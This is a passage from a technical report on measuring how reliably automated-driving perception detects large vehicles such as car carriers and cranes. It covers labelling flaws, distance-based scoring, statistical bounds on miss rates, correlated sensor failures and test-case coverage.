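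The path condition is hard to apply with a classifier that receives only a cropped region of an image or a cluster of lidar points. A flatbed on the hard shoulder can look the same as one in the lane, but only the one in the lane is an obstacle. A classifier that labels a bridge as large is right about its size, even if the car then brakes unnecessarily. The team has to decide whether to score the classifier on size or the whole system on whether it correctly detects something in the way.

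*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) offers a stricter version of the path condition for motorways. An object is relevant if it could change the set of safe trajectories open to the car. The method assumes the worst about what the other vehicle does, and assumes that the car brakes only at a guaranteed minimum after its reaction time. It also treats each object as a point with a radius, so a 20-metre carrier becomes a circle 10 metres in radius, and some carriers that are well clear of the lane will be included. Including them is reasonable when the aim is to list the objects that the ground truth must not leave out.

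### What the public datasets label

Human annotators usually supply the ground truth, following rules written for another purpose. For nuScenes, the data-labelling company Scale AI chose the classes and wrote the instructions. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The robotaxi company Waymo describes the box format for its public dataset, Waymo Open. The *Waymo Open Dataset* page in the documentation for py123d, a software library that converts driving datasets, lists the box types.

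| | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 23 | Vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign, plus "unknown" |
| Trailer | Own class, separate from truck | No class of its own |
| Crane | No class of its own; the nearest is construction vehicle | No class of its own |
| Boxes | Level, and turn only about the vertical axis | Level, and turn only about the vertical axis |
| Left out | Objects with no lidar or radar point | Some zones, such as the opposite side of a highway |

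In nuScenes, an articulated car carrier can have two boxes of different classes, while in Waymo Open it shares the "vehicle" type with cars. A high score for that type is very little evidence of how well a classifier handles trailers. Kumar and colleagues pool big vehicles into one "large" category in their KITTI-360 results, which causes a similar problem.

These class lists leave open whether each car on a carrier gets its own box and whether the box around a crane includes the boom. A team that reuses a dataset has to look up both rules in the annotators' instructions and then check some examples, since annotators don't always follow the instructions.

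Level bounding boxes fit a sloping crane boom poorly. If a boom 20 metres long and 0.8 metres deep slopes at 30 degrees, the smallest level box around it is nearly 18 metres long and 11 metres high, and the boom fills only about 8% of the box's side. If a detector reports only the boom's low end, the part a car would hit, its detection overlaps the full box so little that a benchmark counts it as a miss.

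*Labeling System for a Vehicle Appendage* (2023), a US patent application, gives the example of a truck whose box leaves out its attached ramp, and warns that an automated vehicle could crash into the ramp. It proposes drawing a second box around the ramp and linking it to the truck's box. The same method could work for an excavator's arm, and presumably for a crane's boom. In its *Annotation Instructions*, the labelling firm Kognic uses a similar link between a towed object and whatever is pulling it. Such links would let testers count a tractor, its trailer, the ramps and eight carried cars as one encounter.

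Rare classes also have few examples. Scale AI counts 493,322 boxes for cars in nuScenes, but only 24,860 for trailers and 14,671 for construction vehicles. Annotators labelled two frames per second in 20-second scenes, so one vehicle can account for 40 boxes. The construction-vehicle boxes could therefore come from fewer than 400 vehicles, and the class label doesn't show how many of those were cranes.

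### How labels hide misses and invent them

A benchmark compares the detector's output with labels, so if a label is wrong, the benchmark can count a miss that never happened or fail to count a real one.

| On the road | Label | Detector's report | Benchmark result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty carrier | None | Nothing | No error | Miss |
| Empty carrier | None | One truck | False alarm | Detection |
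| Loaded carrier | One box per carried car | One truck | Several misses and a false alarm | Detection |
| Carrier 20 m long | Box 12 m long | Truck 20 m long | Miss and false alarm | Detection |

The last row could easily occur in nuScenes. Fong and colleagues explain that beyond lidar range, annotators took an object's distance from radar and its width from the camera image. They often couldn't observe its length, so they used the typical length for that type of vehicle. If a typical trailer is 12 metres long and a carrier is 20, a detector that places the carrier perfectly is still 4 metres from the centre of the label and fails under a rule that allows 2 metres.

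The nuScenes team also kept each object's box the same size throughout a scene. No fixed box can fit a crane that lowers its boom during the scene, or a carrier that lets down its ramps. In its size checks, the team found that construction vehicles had the most irregular sizes.

Missing labels are harder to find than badly drawn ones. Scale AI checked the quality of the nuScenes labels in several rounds, but the nuScenes team still found several missing labels when it rendered each scene as a video with the boxes drawn in. The team's rule of dropping boxes without lidar or radar points can hide a detector's miss, as described earlier. It can also penalise a camera-only detector for missing objects that aren't visible in any camera image but are labelled because lidar or radar detected them. Fong and colleagues call this penalty unfair.

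Missing labels can lower the measured miss rate if annotators tend to overlook the same vehicles as the detector. Suppose a test contains 100 car carriers and the detector misses 10 of them. If annotators overlook 5 carriers at random, the measured rate stays near 10%. But a dark, open frame is hard for people to spot too. If all 5 unlabelled carriers are among the 10 that the detector missed, the measured rate falls to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%.

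The overlap is likely to be larger when annotators start from the output of the system under test. The patent application mentions that a car's own perception software may generate some of the labels, which people or other software can revise later. Correcting a box is quick, while finding an object with no box means searching the whole scene, so an annotator in a hurry will do more correcting than searching.

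### Misses that leave no trace in fleet logs

Even a manufacturer with thousands of cars on the road would struggle to count misses directly. Cars can't upload everything they record, so the software usually saves data around particular events, such as hard braking, a driver taking over or a crash. Failing to detect an object doesn't trigger a save by itself.

In an invented example, a fleet encounters a car carrier in its path 1,000 times and fails to detect it 20 times. In 15 of these cases nothing happens, because the carrier drives off or the car turns or stops for some other reason. In four the driver brakes, and one ends in a crash. The log then contains 980 detections and 5 misses, which gives a miss rate of about 0.5% instead of 2%. The other 15 encounters are not logged at all, so nothing in the log indicates that they happened.

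Engineers have four main ways of finding silent misses:

| Method | How it works | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Later frames | Trace an object back from the point where the car finally detected it | Objects the car never detected |
| Second sensor | Look for lidar or radar returns where the camera's object list is empty | Open frames with few returns, and objects out of range |
| Offline model | Run the recording through a larger network with no time limit | Objects that were rare in both networks' training data |
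| Human audit | Have people watch recordings chosen at random | Objects too rare to turn up in the sample, or that people overlook |

Later frames are most useful for finding earlier misses when the vehicle is stationary. If the car detects a stopped carrier at 40 metres on a straight, open road, the carrier must have been there when the car was 150 metres away, and software can mark every earlier frame in which the car didn't detect it as a miss. For a moving carrier, the software has to estimate where it was. Offline models can also use later frames, which is one reason the patent application gives for expecting them to label more accurately than the software in the car. But developers often train both on the same labels. If those labels contain no cranes, agreement between the offline model and the car's software is weak evidence that no crane was there.

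A human audit is the method least tied to the system's own weaknesses, but it is slow. If a carrier blocks the lane once in 500 hours of driving, auditors watching randomly chosen footage will need 500 hours, on average, to find one such encounter. They can find more carriers and cranes by choosing footage from roads near vehicle depots and building sites, but they then have to correct for these roads being atypical.

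All of this depends on saved recordings. A fleet that saves only triggered clips discards the footage of most silent misses, so some cars have to record continuously or at random times.

Comparing two methods of finding misses can give an estimate of how many both have overlooked. Suppose a lidar check and a human audit cover the same recordings. The lidar check finds 30 misses, the audit finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The lidar check therefore found 60% of the audit's misses. If it also found 60% of all misses, there were 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 different misses, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the methods fail independently. They may instead tend to overlook the same objects, such as empty carriers at dusk, in which case the true total would be higher than 50.

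### Scoring by required distance

Even with perfect labels, overall average precision (AP) would be the wrong score, because a few missed carriers hardly change it. An average can hide large differences between classes. In the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, a lidar detector averaged 30.5% over ten classes but scored 68.4% on cars, 23.4% on trailers and 4.1% on construction vehicles. Its score on construction vehicles was still only 9.4% even when the detected centre could be up to 4 metres off.

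AP also depends heavily on which objects are counted. In the same supplement, AP for bicycles rose from 1% to 30% when scoring was limited to roads and pavements, because bicycles elsewhere tended to be parked and partly hidden. A score used to assess braking should count only objects that the car might hit.

For each encounter, the important question is whether the system detected the obstacle early enough to stop. A car travelling at speed v covers v × t metres during the system's delay t. It then brakes with a deceleration a. Its speed falls to zero after v² / 2a metres, so the required distance is

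d = v × t + v² / 2a

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, d is about 28 metres at 35 mph (56 km/h), 95 metres at 69 mph (111 km/h) and 127 metres at 130 km/h. The deceleration is lower than the 8 metres per second squared used earlier for hard braking on a dry road, to leave some margin for damp roads and worn tyres. Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. At 69 mph, another half-second of delay adds 15 metres, and a slippery road that allows only 4 metres per second squared adds 40 metres.

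An encounter then counts as a success if the system reports the obstacle, under any class name, before the car is closer than d, and keeps reporting it until the car has stopped or passed. Testers should measure the distance to the nearest part in the path, not to the centre. The score is the share of encounters that succeed. Here is an invented example:

| Encounter | Speed | Required distance | Detected continuously from | Result |
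|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box trailer across the lane | 69 mph | 95 m | 140 m | Success |
| Loaded carrier, seen from behind | 69 mph | 95 m | 120 m | Success |
| Empty carrier across the lane | 69 mph | 95 m | 60 m | Failure |
| Empty carrier across the lane | 35 mph | 28 m | 60 m | Success |
| Crane boom across the lane | 35 mph | 28 m | Never | Failure |

The score is 60%. The system detects the empty carrier at the same distance in both of its test cases but fails only at the higher speed, where the car would still be doing about 46 mph when it reached the carrier. A team that can't improve the detector could therefore turn this failure into a success by limiting the speed.

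The requirement for continuous detection matters because trackers lose objects. The nuScenes tracking benchmark measures the time until a tracker first detects an object and the longest gap in tracking afterwards. In the 2019 challenge, the winning entry had an average longest gap of 1.38 seconds. At 69 mph a car travels 43 metres in that time, nearly half the required distance. These measures don't take into account the car's speed or its distance from the object, so they treat a one-second delay the same when a carrier is 300 metres away, where it is harmless, as at 95 metres, where it may cause a crash.

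Some obstacles enter the path when the car is already closer than the required distance. At Delray Beach, the car was about 80 metres away when the truck began to pass in front of it. A system that waited for the truck to enter the lane would have failed by this standard, however quickly it then reacted. Testers should include such encounters, counting from the moment the obstacle was visible and heading for the lane. They should list separately any encounters in which nothing was visible in time.

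The score does not count false alarms, so it means little without the number of unwanted brakings per 1,000 kilometres. It also needs labels at long range. The 50-metre limit in the nuScenes scoring rules is enough only for speeds up to about 78 km/h.

### Safety-weighted metrics

Researchers have proposed several other scores that give more weight to dangerous errors. The planning KL-divergence, mentioned earlier, compares the positions a planner predicts for the car over the next four seconds using the detector's objects with those it predicts using the labelled objects. A score of zero means the detector's errors did not change the planner's predictions.

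Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, compared two detectors on 10 nuScenes scenes. The detector with the higher AP (0.45 against 0.32) did far worse on planning, with a median divergence of 22.7 against 1.0. They attribute this to errors in size, heading and speed, which AP does not measure.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi also tried keeping low-confidence reports of objects that would be dangerous if real, judged by distance, collision course and time to collision. In one scene, this rule restored a bus that the usual confidence threshold had removed, and the planned path improved. But over all 10 scenes the median divergence rose slightly, to 27.3 at best, because the rule also kept many false detections. An average over scenes can therefore hide a recovered bus, just as AP hides a missed one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi warn that the divergence measures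 distance from the ideal path, not safety, and Mori and colleagues note that such results are valid only for the planner that produced them.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) combines more factors. It tests detectors of that time, although the preprint appeared only in December 2025. Its score starts from ordinary detection and tracking accuracy. If the system misses an object on a possible collision course, the metric multiplies the score by a factor between 0.9, for a collision with almost no effect, and 0, for one that would probably kill someone. The factor depends on the impact speed and the type of road user. Late detection lowers the score further.

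In one scene, a detector scored zero on Volk and colleagues' metric because it missed a cyclist on a collision course, although it found five of nine objects with no false alarms. That result is sensible, but they group trucks with cars as road users with a crumple zone, and the side of a trailer has none, as the two Florida crashes showed. Their verbal grades also warrant caution, because they set the boundaries by judgement and didn't compare them with injury data. For example, they describe a score between 0.4 and 0.6 as "good, low probability of minor injuries".

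Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, weight errors pixel by pixel. One of their criteria gives more weight to errors in areas crowded with pedestrians and riders, which makes sense in a city but would give less weight to a misclassified crane on an empty motorway. Another gives more weight to objects in unusual places, but relies on the class the network predicted. If the network mistakes a crane's boom for sky in a part of the image where sky is normal, this criterion adds little weight to the error.

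| Method | What makes an error count for more | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning KL-divergence | Change in the planned path | nuScenes |
| Ceccarelli and Montecchi | Distance, collision course, time to collision | 10 nuScenes scenes |
| Volk and colleagues | Collision course, impact speed, type of road user, late detection | KITTI and simulated scenes |
| Mori and colleagues | Whether the object could limit the car's safe trajectories (yes or no) | Examples from a motorway dataset |
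| Breitenstein and colleagues | Crowding, low confidence, unusual place, time to collision, cost of an accident | Cityscapes images |

None of these tests compared the scores with actual collisions. Ceccarelli and Montecchi reviewed earlier safety-weighted metrics and found that their developers had "rarely or insufficiently" demonstrated any gain in safety. Fong and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a finding that nuScenes's composite score, which includes errors in size, heading and speed, tracks planning performance better than AP does. Testing a metric against collisions would require several versions of a system, each with enough crashes to compare, and no developer is likely to have that many crashes involving car carriers.

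The required-distance score hasn't been tested against collisions either. Its advantage is that a failure has a plain physical meaning: the car could not have stopped in time by braking at the assumed rate. Whether it would have crashed also depends on the room to steer around the obstacle and, in a Level 2 car, on the driver.

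## How many encounters a safety claim needs

The required-distance score gives each encounter a pass or a fail. A system that misses one large vehicle in 50 still has a 13% chance of passing 100 encounters in a row, because 0.98^100 is about 0.13. A team therefore can't conclude from 100 passes alone that its system hardly ever misses a large vehicle.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system misses each large vehicle with probability p, and no encounter affects another. The chance of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

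(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n encounters without a miss, the upper limit is therefore about 3/n. To show the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 encounters with no misses. If its cars meet a large vehicle in their path once every 500 miles (an invented figure), that takes about 15 million miles.

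A system that misses one obstacle can still pass, but the test then needs more encounters. The number of misses in many encounters follows a Poisson distribution, so the team looks for the expected number of misses, λ, at which the chance of one miss or none is 5%. Solving (1 + λ) × e^(−λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, which takes about 47,000 encounters at the permitted rate of 1 miss in 10,000. The last column of the table shows how often a good system would pass if its true miss rate were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate.

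| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Miles at one per 500 | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 15 million | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 24 million | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 31 million | 39% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 39 million | 46% |

A system twice as good as required would fail the shortest test more than three times in four. It would have to be ten times as good as required to have a 74% chance of passing.

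The team must choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 encounters and extends the test to 47,400 after a single miss, a system that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

At 95% confidence, a system no better than the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20, but a pass does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system is good enough. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) also considers 99.99% confidence, which raises the factor from 3 to 9.2 and the number of encounters from 30,000 to 92,000.

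The bound also applies only to the mixture of vehicles in the test. If one in 50 of the 30,000 encounters is with a car carrier, the test contains 600 of these encounters. Detecting the carrier in all 600 shows only that the miss rate for carriers is below 1 in 200.

### Frames and repeated passes

Suppose a recording contains 300 encounters of 100 frames each, and the detector finds the vehicle in every frame. The formula should use the 300 encounters rather than the 30,000 frames, because successive frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same place in the same light, and a detector that handles one will usually handle the next. The upper limit is therefore 1%.

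Frame-level rates can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose a detector misses carriers in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if the detector misses 20 frames in a row, which is one second at 50 milliseconds per frame. If misses were independent between frames, the probability of missing a given 20 frames in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. But if the 10% comes from one carrier in ten that the detector never finds, the probability is 1 in 10. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception components, therefore requires a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula can differ between driving conditions.

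Spacing the frames out only partly solves the problem of correlation between them. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains once the car has driven 10 metres, which they acknowledge is an ad hoc choice. This may be reasonable for driving in general, but on a 200-metre approach to a stopped car carrier it would mean treating 20 samples of the same truck as independent.

Repeated encounters with the same object cause similar trouble. If a crane stands beside a road for a month and the fleet passes it 1,000 times, those passes are worth far fewer than 1,000 encounters. Survey statisticians use this correction:

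effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of passes, m is the number of passes per crane and ρ is the correlation between the results of two passes of the same crane. With one crane, n and m are both 1,000. The passes are then equivalent to about 10 independent encounters if ρ is 0.1, and to 2 if ρ is 0.5.

If a test produces no misses, the team cannot calculate ρ, because every result is the same. The team can look at detection distances instead. If the system first detects one crane at 140 to 150 metres on every pass and another at 80 to 90, passes of the same crane are highly correlated. This is only a guide, as the correlation between misses may differ. The cautious alternative is to count each crane once and record a fail if the system failed on any pass.

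Encounters with different vehicles on one drive also share weather, roads and sensor condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that nuScenes scenes cut from the same drive are not independent, so the effective sample can be smaller than the number of scenes. A team should therefore group its encounters by vehicle, place and drive before counting them.

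### Types that the test never included

Some vehicles the system will meet in service were not in the test at all. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter is with a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of encounters)

If a team has logged 10,000 encounters, and 120 of them were with types it saw only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be with a new type is 1.2%. The estimate treats an encounter picked at random from the log as the next one. Its type would be new only if it appeared nowhere among the other 9,999, which is true of 120 encounters in 10,000.

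At one encounter every 500 miles, with 1.2% of encounters involving a new type, the system would meet a new type about every 42,000 miles. If it missed one new type in ten, these vehicles alone would cause a miss in 0.12% of encounters, or 1 in 830. To keep that rate below 1 in 10,000, the system would have to miss fewer than 1 new type in 120.

The zero-failure bound already covers this risk on average if the 30,000 test encounters are a random sample of what the cars will meet in service, because rare types had a fair chance to appear. In that case, the risk does not need to be added to the bound. The Good-Turing estimate matters most when a team builds its evidence type by type, for example by testing 40 chosen vehicles on a track. Even a thorough test of those 40 may provide no evidence about the 1.2%.

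The estimate depends on what counts as a type. Few types will appear only once if all cranes count as one type, but many will if an empty carrier with its ramps down is a different type from a full one with its ramps up. Types should be narrow enough that detecting one example is good evidence of detecting the others. Repeated passes also distort the estimate, because a type represented by a single crane no longer counts as seen once if the fleet passes that crane 50 times.

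### Heavy tails

A 1.2% chance of meeting something new could shrink quickly with more driving or hardly at all, depending on how rare the unseen types are. The two invented worlds below give the same Good-Turing estimate after 10,000 encounters.

| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting each rare type, per encounter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Types seen exactly once | 120 | 120 |
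| Types seen exactly twice | 60 | 0 or 1 |
| Types not yet seen | 120 | 12,000 |
| Chance that the next encounter is a new type | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| The same chance after 100,000 encounters | below 0.001% | 1.1% |

Collecting ten times as much data nearly solves the problem if the distribution of obstacle types is light-tailed, but changes almost nothing if it is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, fixing any one type removes a millionth of the exposure. A team can get an early indication of which case applies by counting the types it has seen twice.

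Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that public roads are heavy-tailed, with so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk is significant even though each one is very unlikely. He compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets, which is unlikely to contain a grand prize even though grand prizes matter most. Many rare events are new combinations of ordinary things. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a portable one involve the same elements but call for different behaviour. A loaded car carrier is also a combination of ordinary things, a truck and cars.

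He also doubts that retraining reliably fixes a known failure, and cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning, where one network handles everything from sensor data to driving, makes bad behaviour hard to remove, but calls this speculation.

Koopman says developers first tried to solve the problem by collecting more data until they had captured every edge case. He thinks the industry has since found that there are too many. He agrees in principle that developers don't need to catch them all, because the remaining risk only has to be acceptable, but he thinks that level is easily a decade away, if developers can reach it at all. He also grants that human drivers meet things they have never seen before, but says they often notice when something feels wrong and slow down to gain time.

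A better reply for large obstacles is that a heavy tail of vehicle types need not produce a heavy tail of misses. A thousand models of crane all have a solid chassis that reflects laser pulses, and a class-agnostic detector doesn't have to tell them apart. Testing then has to cover the features that can keep a vehicle from showing up in the sensor data, such as thin rails, high booms and dark surfaces, and there may be few enough of these to test. This argument works for detection, but much less well for prediction.

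Koopman's remedy is remote assistance, where a person at a distance helps a car that can't determine what to do. He notes that the car must first detect that it needs help, and that the assistant may take tens of seconds to understand the scene. A car that has missed a carrier doesn't detect that need, and at 130 km/h it covers 200 metres in 5.5 seconds, so remote assistance can't do much about this failure.

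### Two channels and their shared misses

Showing a miss rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million encounters, which are far harder to collect than 30,000. Redundancy seems to reduce the number needed. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 large vehicle in 1,000, and the car brakes when either reports an obstacle. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same vehicle once in 1,000 × 1,000 encounters, or 1 in a million. The team then only has to test each channel to 1 in 1,000. This takes about 3,700 encounters per channel, rather than the 3,000 needed for a single claim, because both claims must hold at once.

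*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the case for this approach. It calculates that direct validation would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It then argues that some pairs of sensors have unrelated errors, because bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog and rain affect both camera and lidar, but the paper still treats their errors as approximately independent because it expects the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there.

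The arithmetic is very sensitive to that assumption. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the joint miss rate for two channels with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses:

joint miss rate ≈ ρ × p + p²

If 5% of each channel's misses have a shared cause, ρ is about 0.05. The first term is then 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, and the second is still 1 in a million. The system's miss rate is about 50 times the figure from the independent calculation. Halving the unshared misses in both channels would barely help, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared ones. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes the same effect in the protection systems of particle physics, where a comparatively small common cause can account for most of the failure rate of two barriers.

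Sensors can fail together for several reasons. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which both radar and lidar software may fail to separate from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds calibration errors, which shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Training data may be another shared cause, since a camera network and a lidar network that learned from the same labels may both treat a crane as background.

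Researchers have measured considerable dependence between detectors' misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. The fourth column below is the product of the two miss rates, which would be the joint miss rate if the misses were independent.

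| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, all distances | 50.6% | 29.3% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| All classes, 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All classes, 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| All classes, 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| All classes, beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

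The camera detector missed 90% of the trucks that the lidar detector missed. The correlation between their misses on trucks is about 0.5. Some of this is because distant trucks are harder for both sensors to detect, but the misses still coincide more often than independence predicts within every distance band. The figures count objects in single frames, including hidden ones, and a badly placed box counts as a miss, so they are not the rates at which a car would fail to brake. Detectors that miss half of all trucks may also behave differently from a system that misses 1 in 1,000.

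Several networks given the same data also make many of the same errors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, counting misses and false alarms together. One network was wrong on 19.4% of objects, two different networks were both wrong on 9.6%, and five were all wrong on 4.4%. If each of the five had the first one's error rate and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on 0.03%. Giving one network images from five camera positions reduced errors less, to 9.7%. Networks of similar design shared more errors. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of unrelated designs.

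Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between two networks' errors, although only on small image-classification tasks such as recognising handwritten letters. It was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 for networks trained on separate ones. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. On the images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so they made errors on nearly all the same images. That is worrying for redundancy because a confidence threshold can't remove these errors, although some of them may just be wrong labels. At a correlation of 0.6, two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 would jointly miss about 1 in 1,700.

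Proving that a team's own channels are nearly independent takes about as much data as testing the whole system. A claim of 1 in a million requires a correlation of about 0.001 or less, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating this takes millions of encounters. A smaller test can easily miss a correlation that is too high. In 30,000 encounters, each channel in the example would miss about 30 vehicles. If 5% of those misses had shared causes, the expected number of joint misses would be 1.5, and there would be a 22% chance of seeing none.

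A second channel is still worth having, because even when the two channels share 5% of their misses, the system misses obstacles about 20 times less often than either channel alone. But the evidence doesn't support claiming that the system's miss rate is the product of the two channels' rates.

### After a software update

Strictly, the count of encounters goes back to zero after an update, because the team tested a different system. Retraining a network to detect cranes adjusts weights that the network also uses to detect everything else, so the new version may miss a car carrier that the old one detected.

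Few updates could wait for a new count of encounters. Cruise updated 300 robotaxis two days after its collision with the bus. Driving around the clock at 25 mph for those two days, they would have covered 360,000 miles and met about 720 large vehicles at the rate assumed here, enough to show a miss rate below 0.4%.

The usual shortcut is to replay old recordings through the new software. Hoss and colleagues note that stored raw sensor data let a team test different perception algorithms offline. Replay can recover most of the lost evidence if the sensors and their positions haven't changed. But if the team trained the new version on those recordings, or chose it because it did well on them, a good result may show only that the new version fits the old encounters.

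A team also can't erase a miss by retraining the system and replaying the recording. Suppose the old version detected 29,999 vehicles and missed one crane, and the retrained version detects that crane in the recording. The team can't claim 30,000 encounters without a miss, because the other 29,999 detections came from the old version and the new version has been checked only on the crane for which it was retrained.

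Bayesian methods offer a more formal way to reuse evidence. They start with a probability distribution for the miss rate, called the prior, and update it with each result. If every miss rate is equally likely under the prior, 30,000 encounters without a miss give a 95% limit of about 1 in 10,000, as before. A team can then use that result as the prior for the next version. If the team gives it full weight, the new version would meet the target before any driving, because the team would be assuming that both versions have the same miss rate.

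A team can instead give each old encounter less weight. If each counts as half, the 30,000 old encounters count as 15,000, and the new version needs 15,000 more. But the weight of one half is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and data from the old version can't establish that similarity.

Another option is to state the chance that the update broke something. Suppose the team puts this at 5% and assumes that a version that isn't broken misses too few vehicles to matter. If a broken version would miss 1 vehicle in 1,000, then 3,000 new encounters without a miss reduce the 5% to about 0.3%. If it would miss 1 in 5,000, the same encounters reduce it only to 2.8%. The result depends heavily on the miss rate the team assumes for a broken version, and faults that cause few misses are the hardest to rule out.

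### Fleet mileage

The best-known estimates of the driving required are based on deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock took the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. They applied the zero-failure bound to miles instead of encounters, and calculated how long 100 cars would take to drive the required distance, running day and night at 25 mph.

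| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 500 years |
| Rate of reported injuries no higher than the human rate, with none in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |

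Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, reported about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025, roughly 100 times as many, and the fleet has kept growing. The 275 million miles that once looked unattainable are therefore now within reach for the largest operator. A single death would raise that figure to about 435 million, though, and the requirements in the billions of miles are still far off.

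These totals provide little evidence of how well a fleet detects car carriers and cranes. A fleet could have a lower death rate than human drivers and still miss one crane boom in ten, if booms hang across its lane rarely enough. If Waymo's cars met one large vehicle every 500 miles, their 127 million miles would include about 254,000 encounters, over eight times the 30,000 needed. But Waymo drove those miles with many software versions, and nobody outside the company knows how many such vehicles its cars met or missed.

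Labelling 30,000 encounters would be affordable. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one frame costs roughly €0.80 to €22.50, based on German wages in 2019. At 110 frames per encounter, the total is between €2.6 million and €74 million. They estimate that proving better-than-human safety directly, by labelling frames from ordinary driving, would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Finding the encounters is harder. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't do it by driving alone, and suggested supplementing road tests with methods such as accelerated testing and simulation.

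## Finding and building test cases from fleet data and simulation

A fleet can record 30,000 encounters with large vehicles but none with an empty car carrier stopped across the lane at dusk. To find out what its system does in that case, a team has to search for an example or build one. The team can first list the vehicles the system could encounter, then search recorded drives for them, fill the gaps with simulation, and withhold some of the cases from developers so they can't tune the system on them.

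The list comes first because a search can return only vehicles the fleet happened to record. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data-driven cases, which come from recordings, from knowledge-driven cases, which come from experts, and argues that the two complement each other. For large vehicles, the expert knowledge is easy to get. Vehicle registers and manufacturers' catalogues show which machines use the roads in the operational design domain, and crane operators know the positions in which they leave their booms.

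### A coverage table for one car carrier

Each vehicle on the list then needs a table of the conditions in which the system could meet it. This one is for a single model of car carrier:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Every 45 degrees around the carrier | 8 |
| Distance | 40, 80, 120 and 160 m | 4 |
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk, night | 4 |
| Load | Empty, half full, full | 3 |
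| Hidden part | None, one-third, two-thirds | 3 |
| Motion | Stationary, moving | 2 |

The table gives 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,304 combinations. One recorded approach passes through all four distances, so 576 approaches would cover every combination. That is still too many for one model of one vehicle, and the table leaves out rain, ramps and the colour of the carried cars.

Pairwise selection reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Software testers use it because many faults need just one or two particular settings to appear. With three factors of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

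| Test | Load | Light | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Day | Stationary |
| 2 | Empty | Night | Moving |
| 3 | Full | Day | Moving |
| 4 | Full | Night | Stationary |

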